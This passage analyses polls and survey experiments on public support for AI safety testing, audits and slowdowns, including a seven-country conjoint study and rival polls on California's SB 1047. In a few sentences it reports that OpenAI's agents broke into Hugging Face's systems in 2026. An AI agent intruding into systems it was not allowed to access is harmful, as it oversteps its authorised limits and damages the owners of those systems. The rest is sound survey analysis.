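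In the same survey, 81% favoured testing programs that make important decisions, and 77% favoured auditing them. Measures from the two agendas therefore had nearly equal support. If everyone answered both questions, at least 58% of respondents favoured both the tests and the treaty (81 + 77 − 100 = 58). This overlap is better evidence of common ground than two equal percentages from separate surveys, because it shows that most of these voters did not see the two agendas as rivals. But they supported a different measure for each danger, and the survey had no question on whether a single test or audit could deal with both.

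The 2025 survey omitted this treaty and covered only one banning weapons that fire without a human decision. The 2026 survey described the treaty on large-scale AI in a single sentence, without explaining "large-scale", and 77% again favoured it. That result is less informative about views on catastrophic risk, because respondents could have taken "large-scale AI" to mean any AI program with many users, such as a popular chatbot.

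### The same questions without the arguments

The Program for Public Consultation's *National Common Ground Surveys* (2026) put seven AI proposals to about 2,000 adults in February 2026. Respondents read a sentence or two about each proposal and then chose "favor" or "oppose". They were not shown arguments for and against the proposals or a comparison with drugs.

| Proposal | 2024, with briefing | 2025, with briefing | 2026, brief question |
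|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI programs before use in important decisions | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Audit such programs already in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Disclose training data to the government | 72% | 74% | not asked |
| Label deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| Create a federal agency for AI | 74% | not asked | 80% |
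| Work towards a treaty on large-scale AI | 77% | not asked | 77% |
| Work towards a treaty banning autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | 79% |

For the five proposals in both the 2025 and 2026 surveys, support averaged 78.2% with the briefing and 79.8% without it. Either the briefing and arguments changed few minds, or they moved similar numbers of people in each direction. The drug comparison probably added little to support for testing, since support was almost the same without it.

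This comparison is rough because the surveys were six months apart and the wording changed in other ways. The 2026 question on audits, for example, mentioned only the government as the auditor, while the 2025 version allowed independent third parties. Some of the four-point drop could come from people who distrust the government, but chance could also explain the drop, because the difference between two surveys of this size has a margin of error of about 4 points.

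The brief questions were not neutral either. The one on testing began with the aim of testing, which was to ensure that AI programs follow regulations, protect data and avoid unintended bias, and it included no drawbacks.

Between 27 May and 25 June 2026, the team repeated the questions with 19,564 adults in 11 states and 28 congressional districts with competitive elections. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that support across these places ranged from 71% to 85% for testing, from 70% to 84% for the treaty on large-scale AI, and from 58% to 77% for audits. The consistent majorities are more informative than the differences between places, because some districts had only about 400 respondents and margins of error reached 7.6 points. With 39 results, the lowest and highest would differ considerably even if opinion were the same everywhere.

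The AI questions were part of a longer series in which majorities of both parties nationally supported 106 policies. That number is high partly because of how the policies were chosen. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the team picked policies that had already won support from both parties in its earlier surveys, which also presented arguments. The series can show whether such support lasts and holds locally, but not how often Americans agree about policy in general.

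In the February survey, support for two other proposals was 20 to 30 points lower than support for testing AI: 49% favoured opening wildlife lands to oil and gas production, and 56% favoured gradually raising the retirement age to 68. Acquiescence alone can't explain this gap. A more likely reason is that each of the two proposals had an obvious drawback, whereas the questions on AI mentioned none.

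### How firm the support is

All these surveys relied on opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer questionnaires, often for a small payment. The 2025 survey's response rate of 7.9% is not unusually low, since Pew's overall rate is lower. The way people join is a more serious problem, because nobody can calculate the chance that a particular American would end up in an opt-in sample. Pew, by contrast, recruits its panel at random. The Maryland team weighted its respondents to match the population on traits such as age, income, education and party. Weighting can't correct for traits the team did not measure, such as an interest in policy that makes someone willing to read ten arguments about software testing. The stated margin of error of 3 points does not include errors of this kind.

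A survey with a better sample gives some support for the general direction of these results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the survey's panel as probability-based, which means that the researchers used chance to select whom to approach instead of relying on volunteers. But the question was about regulation in general, so it can't confirm the Maryland figures for testing or audits.

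The Maryland method rules out the possibility that people favoured testing only because nobody had mentioned an objection. At least 48% of the 2025 respondents favoured the tests despite finding it convincing that officials could build their own bias into them (69 + 79 − 100 = 48). They had read that objection moments before giving their final answer.

It is harder to say how the same people would react to a real campaign against a bill. The team did not ask respondents for their opinions before showing them the arguments, or show a randomly chosen group the same proposal without the arguments, so it can't say how many people changed their minds. Respondents read each argument once, with a reply from the other side and no sign of who was behind the argument. In a real campaign, voters may see one side's advertisements for months, hear their party's leaders take a position, or answer polls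 that describe a bill in one side's terms, as happened with California's SB 1047.

Party loyalty could matter a great deal, and support seems less settled within the parties than overall. Between 2024 and 2025, support for testing rose from 76% to 84% among Republicans and fell from 88% to 81% among Democrats. A Republican president took office in between, which may have made Republicans more comfortable with government tests and Democrats less so. But by February 2026, under the same president, Republican support had fallen to 78%. The arguments may have raised it in 2025, or the change from registered voters to all adults may have affected the comparison.

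Respondents read arguments that testing would slow innovation and make products more expensive, but were not told by how much. Many could therefore have found these arguments convincing and still favoured testing because they assumed they would personally lose very little.

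## Public opinion when people must choose between regulation and its costs

A poll can state a cost in the question itself, without a long briefing, as Gallup did in 2025 when it asked about safety rules that slow AI development. Several American polls did the same in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. By then, some AI company leaders were calling for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news of those calls, so many had probably heard some of the arguments before they answered.

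### Safety against speed and the race with China

Support was highest in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 86% of US adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" and 9% opposed the requirement. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

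In other polls, people chose between two priorities. Respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, said whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Registered voters faced a similar choice in December 2025, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In Rutgers' August 2026 survey, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, people chose between strict and minimal regulation.

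| Poll | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer | Result | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Require independent safety standards, even if development slows | Oppose the requirement | 86% to 9% | 5% |
| Fox News | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% | Almost none |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Develop AI safely and responsibly | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% | 4% |
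| Rutgers | Regulate AI strictly because of its risks | Regulate it minimally to promote innovation | 59% to 25% | 16% |

The figure in the last row is probably lower because of the word "strictly". Someone who wants moderate regulation has no good answer to that question, whereas few people would object to developing AI "safely and responsibly".

The 86% support for safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" is weaker evidence than it looks that people accept a cost in return for safety, because most respondents did not regard slower development as a cost. In a separate question, 30% thought AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% thought they should slow down, so 77% already wanted at least a slowdown. According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*,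 an Egyptian news report on the poll, 14% preferred the current pace and 5% wanted companies to speed up.

The 19% who wanted the same pace or a faster one reveal the most about willingness to accept a slowdown. Since 14% of the sample did not support the standards, at least 5% (19 − 14) must have supported them despite preferring not to slow down. That minimum is only about a quarter of the 19%, but the true share could be much higher. The same problem affects the Gallup question.

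Many Americans see losing ground to China as a more serious drawback of regulation. In the Quinnipiac survey, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China and 81% thought safety should come before innovation, so at least half of respondents held both views (69 + 81 − 100 = 50). According to Claims Journal, it is unclear how they would rank the two. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, yet people generally wanted development to slow down.

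The Reuters/Ipsos and Fox News questions come closer to forcing a choice, and respondents favored caution by a wide margin in both. But neither question included the condition that careful development would make the United States lose its lead, so a respondent could choose safety while expecting American companies to stay ahead. Support might be lower for a rule that respondents expected to let China catch up within a year, but none of these polls tested that.

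### Why 77% in one poll and 55% in another

The Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended a week before Quinnipiac's, found that 55% said it would be a good thing to slow down AI development, 22 points below Quinnipiac's 77% for stopping or slowing. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since the stated margins of error are 3 and 3.5 points. Most of it comes from people who took no side, though news between the polls might also have moved opinion slightly.

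| | Quinnipiac survey | Reuters/Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| For slowing or stopping | 77% | 55% |
| Against | 19% | 13% |
| No side | 4% | 32% |
| For slowing or stopping, among those who took a side | 80% | 81% |

The two polls have almost identical results among people who took a side, but the undecided people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll might have divided differently if pressed. About 69% of them (22 of the 32 percentage points) would have had to favour slowing to bring the total to 77%.

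Only 4% of the same Reuters/Ipsos sample took no side when they had to choose between safety and staying ahead, so the respondents were not unusually hesitant people. Something about the question on slowing down must have left more of them undecided. The Straits Times groups people who were unsure with people who did not answer, and does not say whether respondents were shown a "not sure" option. More people usually choose an option when they can see it than when they have to volunteer it.

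Quinnipiac asked people which of four options came closest to their thinking, which encouraged those with only a vague preference to pick one even if they didn't fully agree with it. One option was to stop development, which may also have made slowing down look like the moderate choice. People asked whether a slowdown would be a "good thing" had no such comparison.

The Quinnipiac question also gave a purpose for stopping or slowing, to let someone evaluate the safety of powerful systems. That purpose suggests that the delay would achieve something and eventually end. The Reuters/Ipsos question, as reported, gave no purpose, so respondents would have had to guess why companies would slow down and for how long, which is a good reason to be unsure.

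Support for stopping AI development seems to depend on which alternatives a survey offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until companies could prove it safe. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an alternative, only 30% chose to stop. Many people who would accept a pause may prefer a slowdown. The comparison is rough because the results are a year apart and the institute campaigns for a pause, but growing worry about AI since 2025 should have raised Quinnipiac's later figure.

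The form of the question may also affect results from a single polling firm. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from a consumer advocacy group, cites an Ipsos poll of March 2026 in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Six months later, Ipsos found that 55% called slowing a good thing. The difference is more likely to come from the March question, which asked people whether they agreed with a statement and so encouraged them to say yes, than from a fall in support. The summer's incidents are unlikely to have made Americans less keen on a slowdown, especially since the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September.

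In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The 27% is almost twice the 14% who told Quinnipiac that companies should keep to the current pace. The AP-NORC respondents were judging the pace of development rather than choosing a policy. Some people may think the pace is about right and still accept a delay for a safety check, while others may think it is too fast and still oppose any government attempt to control it.

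Supporters of slowing down outnumber opponents by about four to one in both September polls, though support is 77% in one and 55% in the other. The difference matters mainly for claims that three-quarters of Americans have a settled opinion, because the 55% result leaves about a third who may not have one.

### Questions about tests and reviews

None of the September results so far concerns a specific test or audit. "Independent safety standards" could mean rules that an outside body writes, tests that it runs, or both. The polling firm Verasight asked about more specific measures in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), published on 13 July. It found that 89% of 1,690 adults supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment. The same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results, and 80% supported giving the federal government the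 power to block a risky system.

Support was therefore nine points lower when a bad result could stop a product's release, but four out of five people still supported the measure. The drop is much smaller than the differences between some statements in the expert surveys. Verasight also asked about rules written by the industry. A plurality of 43% thought such rules would mainly benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they would mainly protect the public. People who support an independent review may therefore reject one that the companies design.

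*AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, asked 2,000 adults in October 2025 whether companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". Of these, 76% said yes, 12% said no and 12% were unsure. Proof of safety is a far more demanding standard than a review and may be impossible for a general-purpose model, but the question did not mention its possible costs. Gallup also found in 2025 that majorities supported testing by independent experts. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

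All of these surveys came before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so the incident did not cause the high support for testing. It seems to have had little effect on some broader opinions. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March.

### How a conjoint experiment works

In most of these polls, people considered one cost at a time. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between whole policies whose features vary randomly, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters.

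Suppose a researcher wants to know what kind of audit people prefer. She varies two features. The auditor is either a government agency or a firm that the AI company hires, and a failed audit either blocks the model's release or only leads to a public report. Respondents see two policies at a time, such as these:

- Policy A: a government agency does the audit, and failure blocks the release.
- Policy B: a firm hired by the company does the audit, and failure leads to a public report.

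If someone chooses Policy A, the researcher can't tell whether the auditor or the penalty was the reason. But a computer assigns the features at random, so over thousands of choices government auditors appear about equally often with each penalty. If people consistently choose policies with government auditors more often, the auditor must be the reason.

The table shows invented results. The four figures average 50% because respondents always choose one of two policies.

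| | Failure blocks release | Failure leads to a public report | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government auditor | 64% | 50% | 57% |
| Auditor hired by the company | 46% | 40% | 43% |

The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the change in the chance that people choose a policy when one feature changes, averaged over all combinations of the other features. As a formula:

AMCE = Σ *w*(*r*) × [*P*(*a*, *r*) − *P*(*b*, *r*)]

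Here *a* and *b* are two versions of the feature, and *r* is a combination of the other features. *P*(*a*, *r*) is the share of times people choose a policy with *a* and *r* when they see it, *w*(*r*) is the share of policies that have combination *r*, and Σ means adding up the results for every *r*. For a government auditor, the effect is ½ × (64 − 46) + ½ × (50 − 40) = 14 percentage points. Subtracting the averages in the last column, which researchers call marginal means, also gives 57 − 43 = 14.

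An AMCE combines how many people prefer a feature with how much they care about it, so a positive effect does not show that most people prefer that feature. For example, 100 respondents might choose between pairs of policies that aim at either safety or innovation and apply either nationally or internationally. Forty always choose safety. The other 60 choose the international policy when only one is international, and otherwise choose innovation. When a safety policy is paired with an innovation policy, the safety policy is the only international one a quarter of the time, so the 60 choose it in a quarter of these pairs. Safety is therefore chosen 55% of the time overall (40 + 60 × 0.25), even though most respondents prefer innovation when both policies have the same scope.

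### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Dynata ran the survey in December 2025 through its online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

The proposals for regulating AI had three features:

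- the purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop the regulation
- it would apply at either the national or the international level

Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set, they read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that area. For each pair, they chose the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

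The purpose of regulation mattered most. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed to promote safety rather than innovation. They were about 3 points more likely to choose one if governments rather than technology firms did the regulating, and about 3 points more likely if the regulation was international rather than national. If these effects add up, as Lundgren and Tallberg assume in their predictions, people would choose the most popular design, international safety regulation by governments, about 59% of the time. They would choose the least popular, national regulation by technology firms to promote innovation, about 41% of the time.

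The 12-point difference understates how often people preferred safety when they had to choose between it and innovation. In 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. Safety proposals won 56% of all their contests, so they must have won about 60% of those against innovation proposals. This preference is clear but weaker than in three of the four American polls, where 73% to 86% chose the cautious answer. This is partly because "technological innovation" is an attractive goal in itself, while the less cautious answers in some of those polls suggested haste. The sample also included countries where the preference for safety was weak.

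| Country | Purpose | Who regulates | Level | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Technology firms, slightly | International | 5.28 |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National | 5.59 |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International | 5.30 |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International | 4.77 |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International | 5.07 |
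| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International | 5.54 |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference | 5.40 |

The results for India and South Africa are less certain than samples of 2,000 suggest. Few people with little education joined the panels there, so the analysis gave some of those who did more than 16 times the average weight. Each of these two samples is about as precise as an unweighted sample of 300 people, according to the standard formula *n* / (1 + *s*²), where *n* is the number of respondents and *s* is the standard deviation of weights that average 1. The preference for safety in India fell just short of statistical significance, according to the study's supplement. "No clear preference" in these countries may therefore only reflect imprecise estimates.

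Across all seven countries combined, the preference for safety was similar in the workplace, policing and warfare. Respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms as regulators of workplace AI, but favoured governments for policing and warfare. Support for international regulation was strongest for warfare. People might therefore trust an auditor to check a hiring program but not a military system.

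Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The safety effect was 8.5 points smaller in the first group, and the effect of government authority was 8.6 points larger. Many legislators and AI researchers belong to the first group, so their preferences may be a poor guide to how much the wider public values safety over innovation.

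### Broad support or weak preferences?

In the ratings, even the less popular features averaged above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Lundgren and Tallberg interpret this as broad support for regulating AI that does not depend on particular institutions. Average agreement with the general question of whether AI requires regulation was 5.28 out of 7, which gives their interpretation some support.

The ratings are weaker evidence, because an average can be above 4 even when many respondents are opposed. Half of all firm-led proposals aimed at safety, so the average for technology firms could be above the midpoint even if people disliked firm-led regulation that promotes innovation.

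The way people use rating scales may have raised all the ratings. Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than respondents elsewhere did, and Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to differences in how people use the scales. They therefore treat the choices between proposals as their main measure. But the choices have a different limitation, because respondents had to pick one proposal from each of nine pairs even if they opposed all regulation of AI.

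Respondents distinguished between purposes much more than between institutions. When choosing between a government proposal and a firm-led one, they picked the government proposal only about 53% of the time. They picked the proposal shown first 55.8% of the time, so position on the screen mattered more than whether governments or firms were in charge. The position effect does not bias the estimated effects of the features, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions, but it suggests that many respondents did not feel strongly about who regulates.

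The preference for government was also about 4 points stronger in the second set of questions than in the first, and about 3 points stronger in the third. It averaged only about 3 points overall, so it must have been less than 1 point in the first set. Some respondents may have formed an opinion about who should regulate AI while answering. The preference for safety did not change significantly from set to set.

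Carelessness is a less convincing explanation for the weak preferences. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check that told them to ignore a question about their news sources and select only "Radio" and "TikTok". The estimated preferences were only slightly stronger among people who passed. If everyone who failed had chosen proposals at random, the 12-point safety effect would have been about 20 points among those who passed (12 / 0.61).

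The best interpretation is that people approved of regulating AI in general, preferred regulation that protects them, and had only mild opinions about which institution should provide it. Legislators therefore have considerable freedom in designing an audit, and a campaign for or against a particular auditor could change many minds.

### No choice between present harms and catastrophe

None of these studies made people choose between the present-harm and catastrophic-risk agendas. Quinnipiac came closest by asking whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) or autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). Fear of autonomous agents belongs to the catastrophic-risk agenda, but harm by humans spans both, since it includes attacks with AI-designed weapons as well as fraud and surveillance.

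The Associated Press and NORC asked adults about protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, but did not ask which should come first if the government lacked the money or staff for both. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers, and a similar share wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control, so at least 60% must have wanted both. Respondents did not rate every goal highly, since the Los Angeles Times reports that only about half considered promoting innovation extremely or very important.

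The seven-country experiment used one phrase, "people's safety against AI harms", to cover all harms. A respondent might have thought of job losses in the workplace questions, biased policing in the next set and loss of human control in the questions on warfare. The similar preference for safety in all three areas suggests that this preference does not depend on one kind of harm. A conjoint experiment could compare the harms directly by varying what an audit looks for, such as discrimination in one policy and dangerous capabilities in another, along with the auditor and the penalty.

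## California's SB 1047: rival polls about an actual bill

Few of the measures in the surveys so far were about to become law, but SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024, combined several of them. At least eight polls asked people about the bill that year, and support ranged from 28% to 78%. Readers can check the pollsters' descriptions against the bill's text. The fight over the bill also showed who still supported testing and audits once they came with legal duties and penalties.

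### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It could also apply to developers who spent more than $10 million on computing power to adapt such a model. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Its definition of critical harm did not include discrimination or surveillance, so the bill belonged to the catastrophic-risk agenda.

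The bill required developers to write a safety protocol, including a testing procedure, before training a model. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, whereas the 2023 survey's statement on assessing risks let companies release a model regardless of the results.

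Under SB 1047, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026, but would have had no power to hold a model back. Company staff in the 2023 survey had supported a different kind of audit, one that examined the model before its release.

The bill also would have required developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Incidents included events that only increased the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights, so many near misses would have counted. The bill would also have protected employees who told the state about dangers.

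If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. The bill also required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled, and large data centres to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

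The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

### Five descriptions of one bill

Supporters and opponents of the bill both used polls. The American Prospect reports that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned the first poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, paid for a national YouGov poll, published as *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

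The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates regulation to prevent catastrophe, ran several polls, beginning with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). After critics objected to such polls, it wrote one with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. The results appear in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, publicised a poll by the firm Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the poll's questions and results.

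| Sponsor | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Words from the description | Support | Oppose | No side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | "test for safety risks before releasing them" | 77% | not given | not given |
| AI Policy Institute | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | "conduct safety tests and create liability" | 59% | 20% | 22% |
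| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | "require small startup companies to potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered US voters | "test for safety risks before releasing them" | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| AI Policy Institute, with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | "implementing safety protocols, conducting audits, and certifying compliance" | 62% | 25% | 13% |

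Two more AIPI polls found 65% support in early August and 70% later that month.

### Why the Chamber's result was so different

In its question, the Chamber described fines for startups that disobeyed "state bureaucrats" and a new state agency that would determine how companies could develop AI, and warned that companies might take jobs elsewhere. It did not mention tests, audits or catastrophes, and gave no argument in favour of the bill. In the previous question, it had told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs.

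According to The American Prospect, the Chamber defended the question by saying it came directly from language in the bill. The size of the fines is roughly right, but the reference to small startups is misleading. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) calls the claim that the bill applied directly to startups perhaps the most widespread error about it. A well-funded startup could have crossed the $10 million threshold for adapting a model, but few small companies spend that much on one model. The question also described orders from bureaucrats, although the bill let developers work out the details of their own safety protocols.

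The supporters' questions also had faults. The two that co-sponsors commissioned included no argument against the bill. AIPI's July question included one, but in it opponents accused supporters of "fear mongering", which may have put off people who were simply worried about costs. The question also mentioned liability only for developers who "did not take appropriate precautions", whom few people would defend.

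No pollster tested different descriptions of the bill on random halves of the same sample, so the exact share of the gap due to wording is unknown. There are still good reasons to think wording explains most of it.

The two polls for the bill's co-sponsors used almost the same description of it. One reached likely California voters by phone and online in May and found 77% support. The other reached registered voters nationwide online in September and found 78%. The similar results suggest that differences in sample and date mattered much less than the description did, though the effects of those differences could have cancelled out.

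The mix of parties cannot explain the gap either. Republicans were the least supportive group in AIPI's July poll, and 44% of them supported the bill. Even if every respondent had been a Republican, support at that rate would have been 16 points above the Chamber's 28%.

The Chamber offered a "neutral" answer while AIPI offered "not sure", but this difference also explains little of the gap in support. Among people who took a side, 38% supported the bill in the Chamber's poll, compared with 75% in AIPI's July poll and 71% in the poll with Ball.

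Other differences are harder to rule out. The firms drew on different online panels, and the Chamber's question came after the one about investment and jobs. The bill also changed between May and September, so the polls were not all about the same text.

### The wording a critic accepted

The poll with Ball is the best single guide to what Californians thought of the bill, because both sides had a say in the question. The question included the new state board, the attorney general's power to sue, and the objection that the bill would concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI. Support was 62%, about the same as AIPI had found with its own wording.

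That is still well below the 78% in the YouGov poll a few days earlier, which gave no opposing argument. A similar share took no side in both polls, but opposition was 25%, compared with 12% in the YouGov poll. The Maryland surveys found almost the same support for testing with and without balanced arguments. Arguments may have reduced support for SB 1047 more because the bill involved lawsuits and a new regulator, although some of the difference could be between Californians and other Americans.

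Support looked weaker still when Ball and AIPI named people and organisations on each side and summarised their reasons. The supporters included Elon Musk and a large union, and the critics included former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. 48% of respondents sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics. Among Democrats, 68% had supported the bill in the first question, but only 50% sided with its supporters in this one. The questions differed in other ways, but a real campaign would also tell voters which side the politicians they trust are on.

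In AIPI's July poll, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it, and 38% did not know. The YouGov poll also asked whether Newsom should sign the bill, without a "not sure" option, and 80% said yes. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) put that figure in its headline. Between the YouGov poll's two questions, the share against the bill rose from 12% to 20%, while the share in favour rose by only two points. If people with an opinion kept it, about four in five of the undecided opposed the bill when they had to choose.

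Voters may not have noticed even important changes to the bill. In early August, AIPI's *Poll* found that 69% wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% preferred Anthropic's proposal to hold companies liable only after a catastrophe. The legislature then moved towards Anthropic's position by limiting fines to cases of harm or imminent danger. Brookings thought this made the bill significantly less protective. Support for the bill in September was within a few points of its early August level. These polls therefore measured support for the idea of a safety law better than support for the bill's actual text.

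### Who supported the text

AI companies were divided. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Musk cautiously supported it. Anthropic supported it only after the amendments, when it wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, often pointed out that every leading AI company had already made voluntary safety commitments. Some of them were therefore opposing legal requirements similar to their own commitments.

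Some employees of the companies that opposed the bill publicly supported it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) describes a statement by about 120 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test their most powerful models. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* puts the number at 113, of whom 37 worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. These 37 took a greater risk than those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" with their employers' approval in 2026. But they were a tiny share of their companies' staff, so their signatures show only that a company's position does not reflect the views of all its employees.

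Leading scientists disagreed about the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of the technology behind today's AI, and their colleagues called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation in *Letter to CA state leadership* (2024) and stressed that it had no licensing regime. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the bill would stifle innovation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

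The bill also had support from organisations that mostly work on present harms. One of its co-sponsors, Economic Security California Action, works on economic policy. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024) lists unions, artists, the National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation among the supporters. Their support is some of the best evidence that people outside the catastrophic-risk community will back its measures, because they endorsed an actual bill. But it does not show that they expected the bill's tests to reduce discrimination or protect jobs. Many may have cared more about establishing that the state could regulate AI companies at all. Other civil society organisations opposed the bill, and one of the critics' arguments in the poll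 with Ball was that AI laws should focus on current harms.

### What the opponents objected to

The objection most directly about the measures themselves concerned testing. Researchers at Caltech called it "virtually impossible" to guarantee that no use of a model would cause catastrophe, though the bill never required a guarantee. It first required "reasonable assurance", which it distinguished from certainty, and later "reasonable care". Still, the critics had identified a real difficulty that surveys leave out, which is deciding how good a test result must be before a company may release its model. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, complained more broadly that the requirements were technically infeasible, according to Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*.

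Other objections were to the duties that came with testing. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), a business coalition agreed that efforts to promote AI safety through regulation were "critical", but criticized the bill's liability rules, customer checks and shutdown requirements. A pollster who asked the coalition's members about AI safety regulation in general, three weeks before the veto, might have recorded unanimous support even though the coalition opposed this bill.

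Open models caused a more fundamental dispute. Li argued that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, because developers cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. The legislature clarified that the duty covered only models under a developer's control. But Brookings notes that a court could still have found it careless to publish the weights of a dangerous model, since people had removed the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A test that found dangerous capabilities might therefore have stopped an open release but not a closed one. In the poll with Ball, 54% worried more about misuse of AI, which is a reason to restrict open releases, and 31% worried more about concentrated power, which is a reason to allow them.

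The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) faults the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether companies used AI in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, a concern close to the present-harm agenda. Yet he told the Senate in the same message that "safety protocols must be adopted". He preferred to judge systems by their use, and experts in the 2024 survey were divided over the related question of compute thresholds.

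Ball had opposed the bill, but after the veto he too endorsed part of it, telling Lawfare that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea in general for the industry". Audits and incident reporting attracted less criticism than liability or open models, which suggests that much of the agreement on those measures was real. That agreement was not enough for the bill to become law, because it also contained more divisive provisions.

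### Narrower laws

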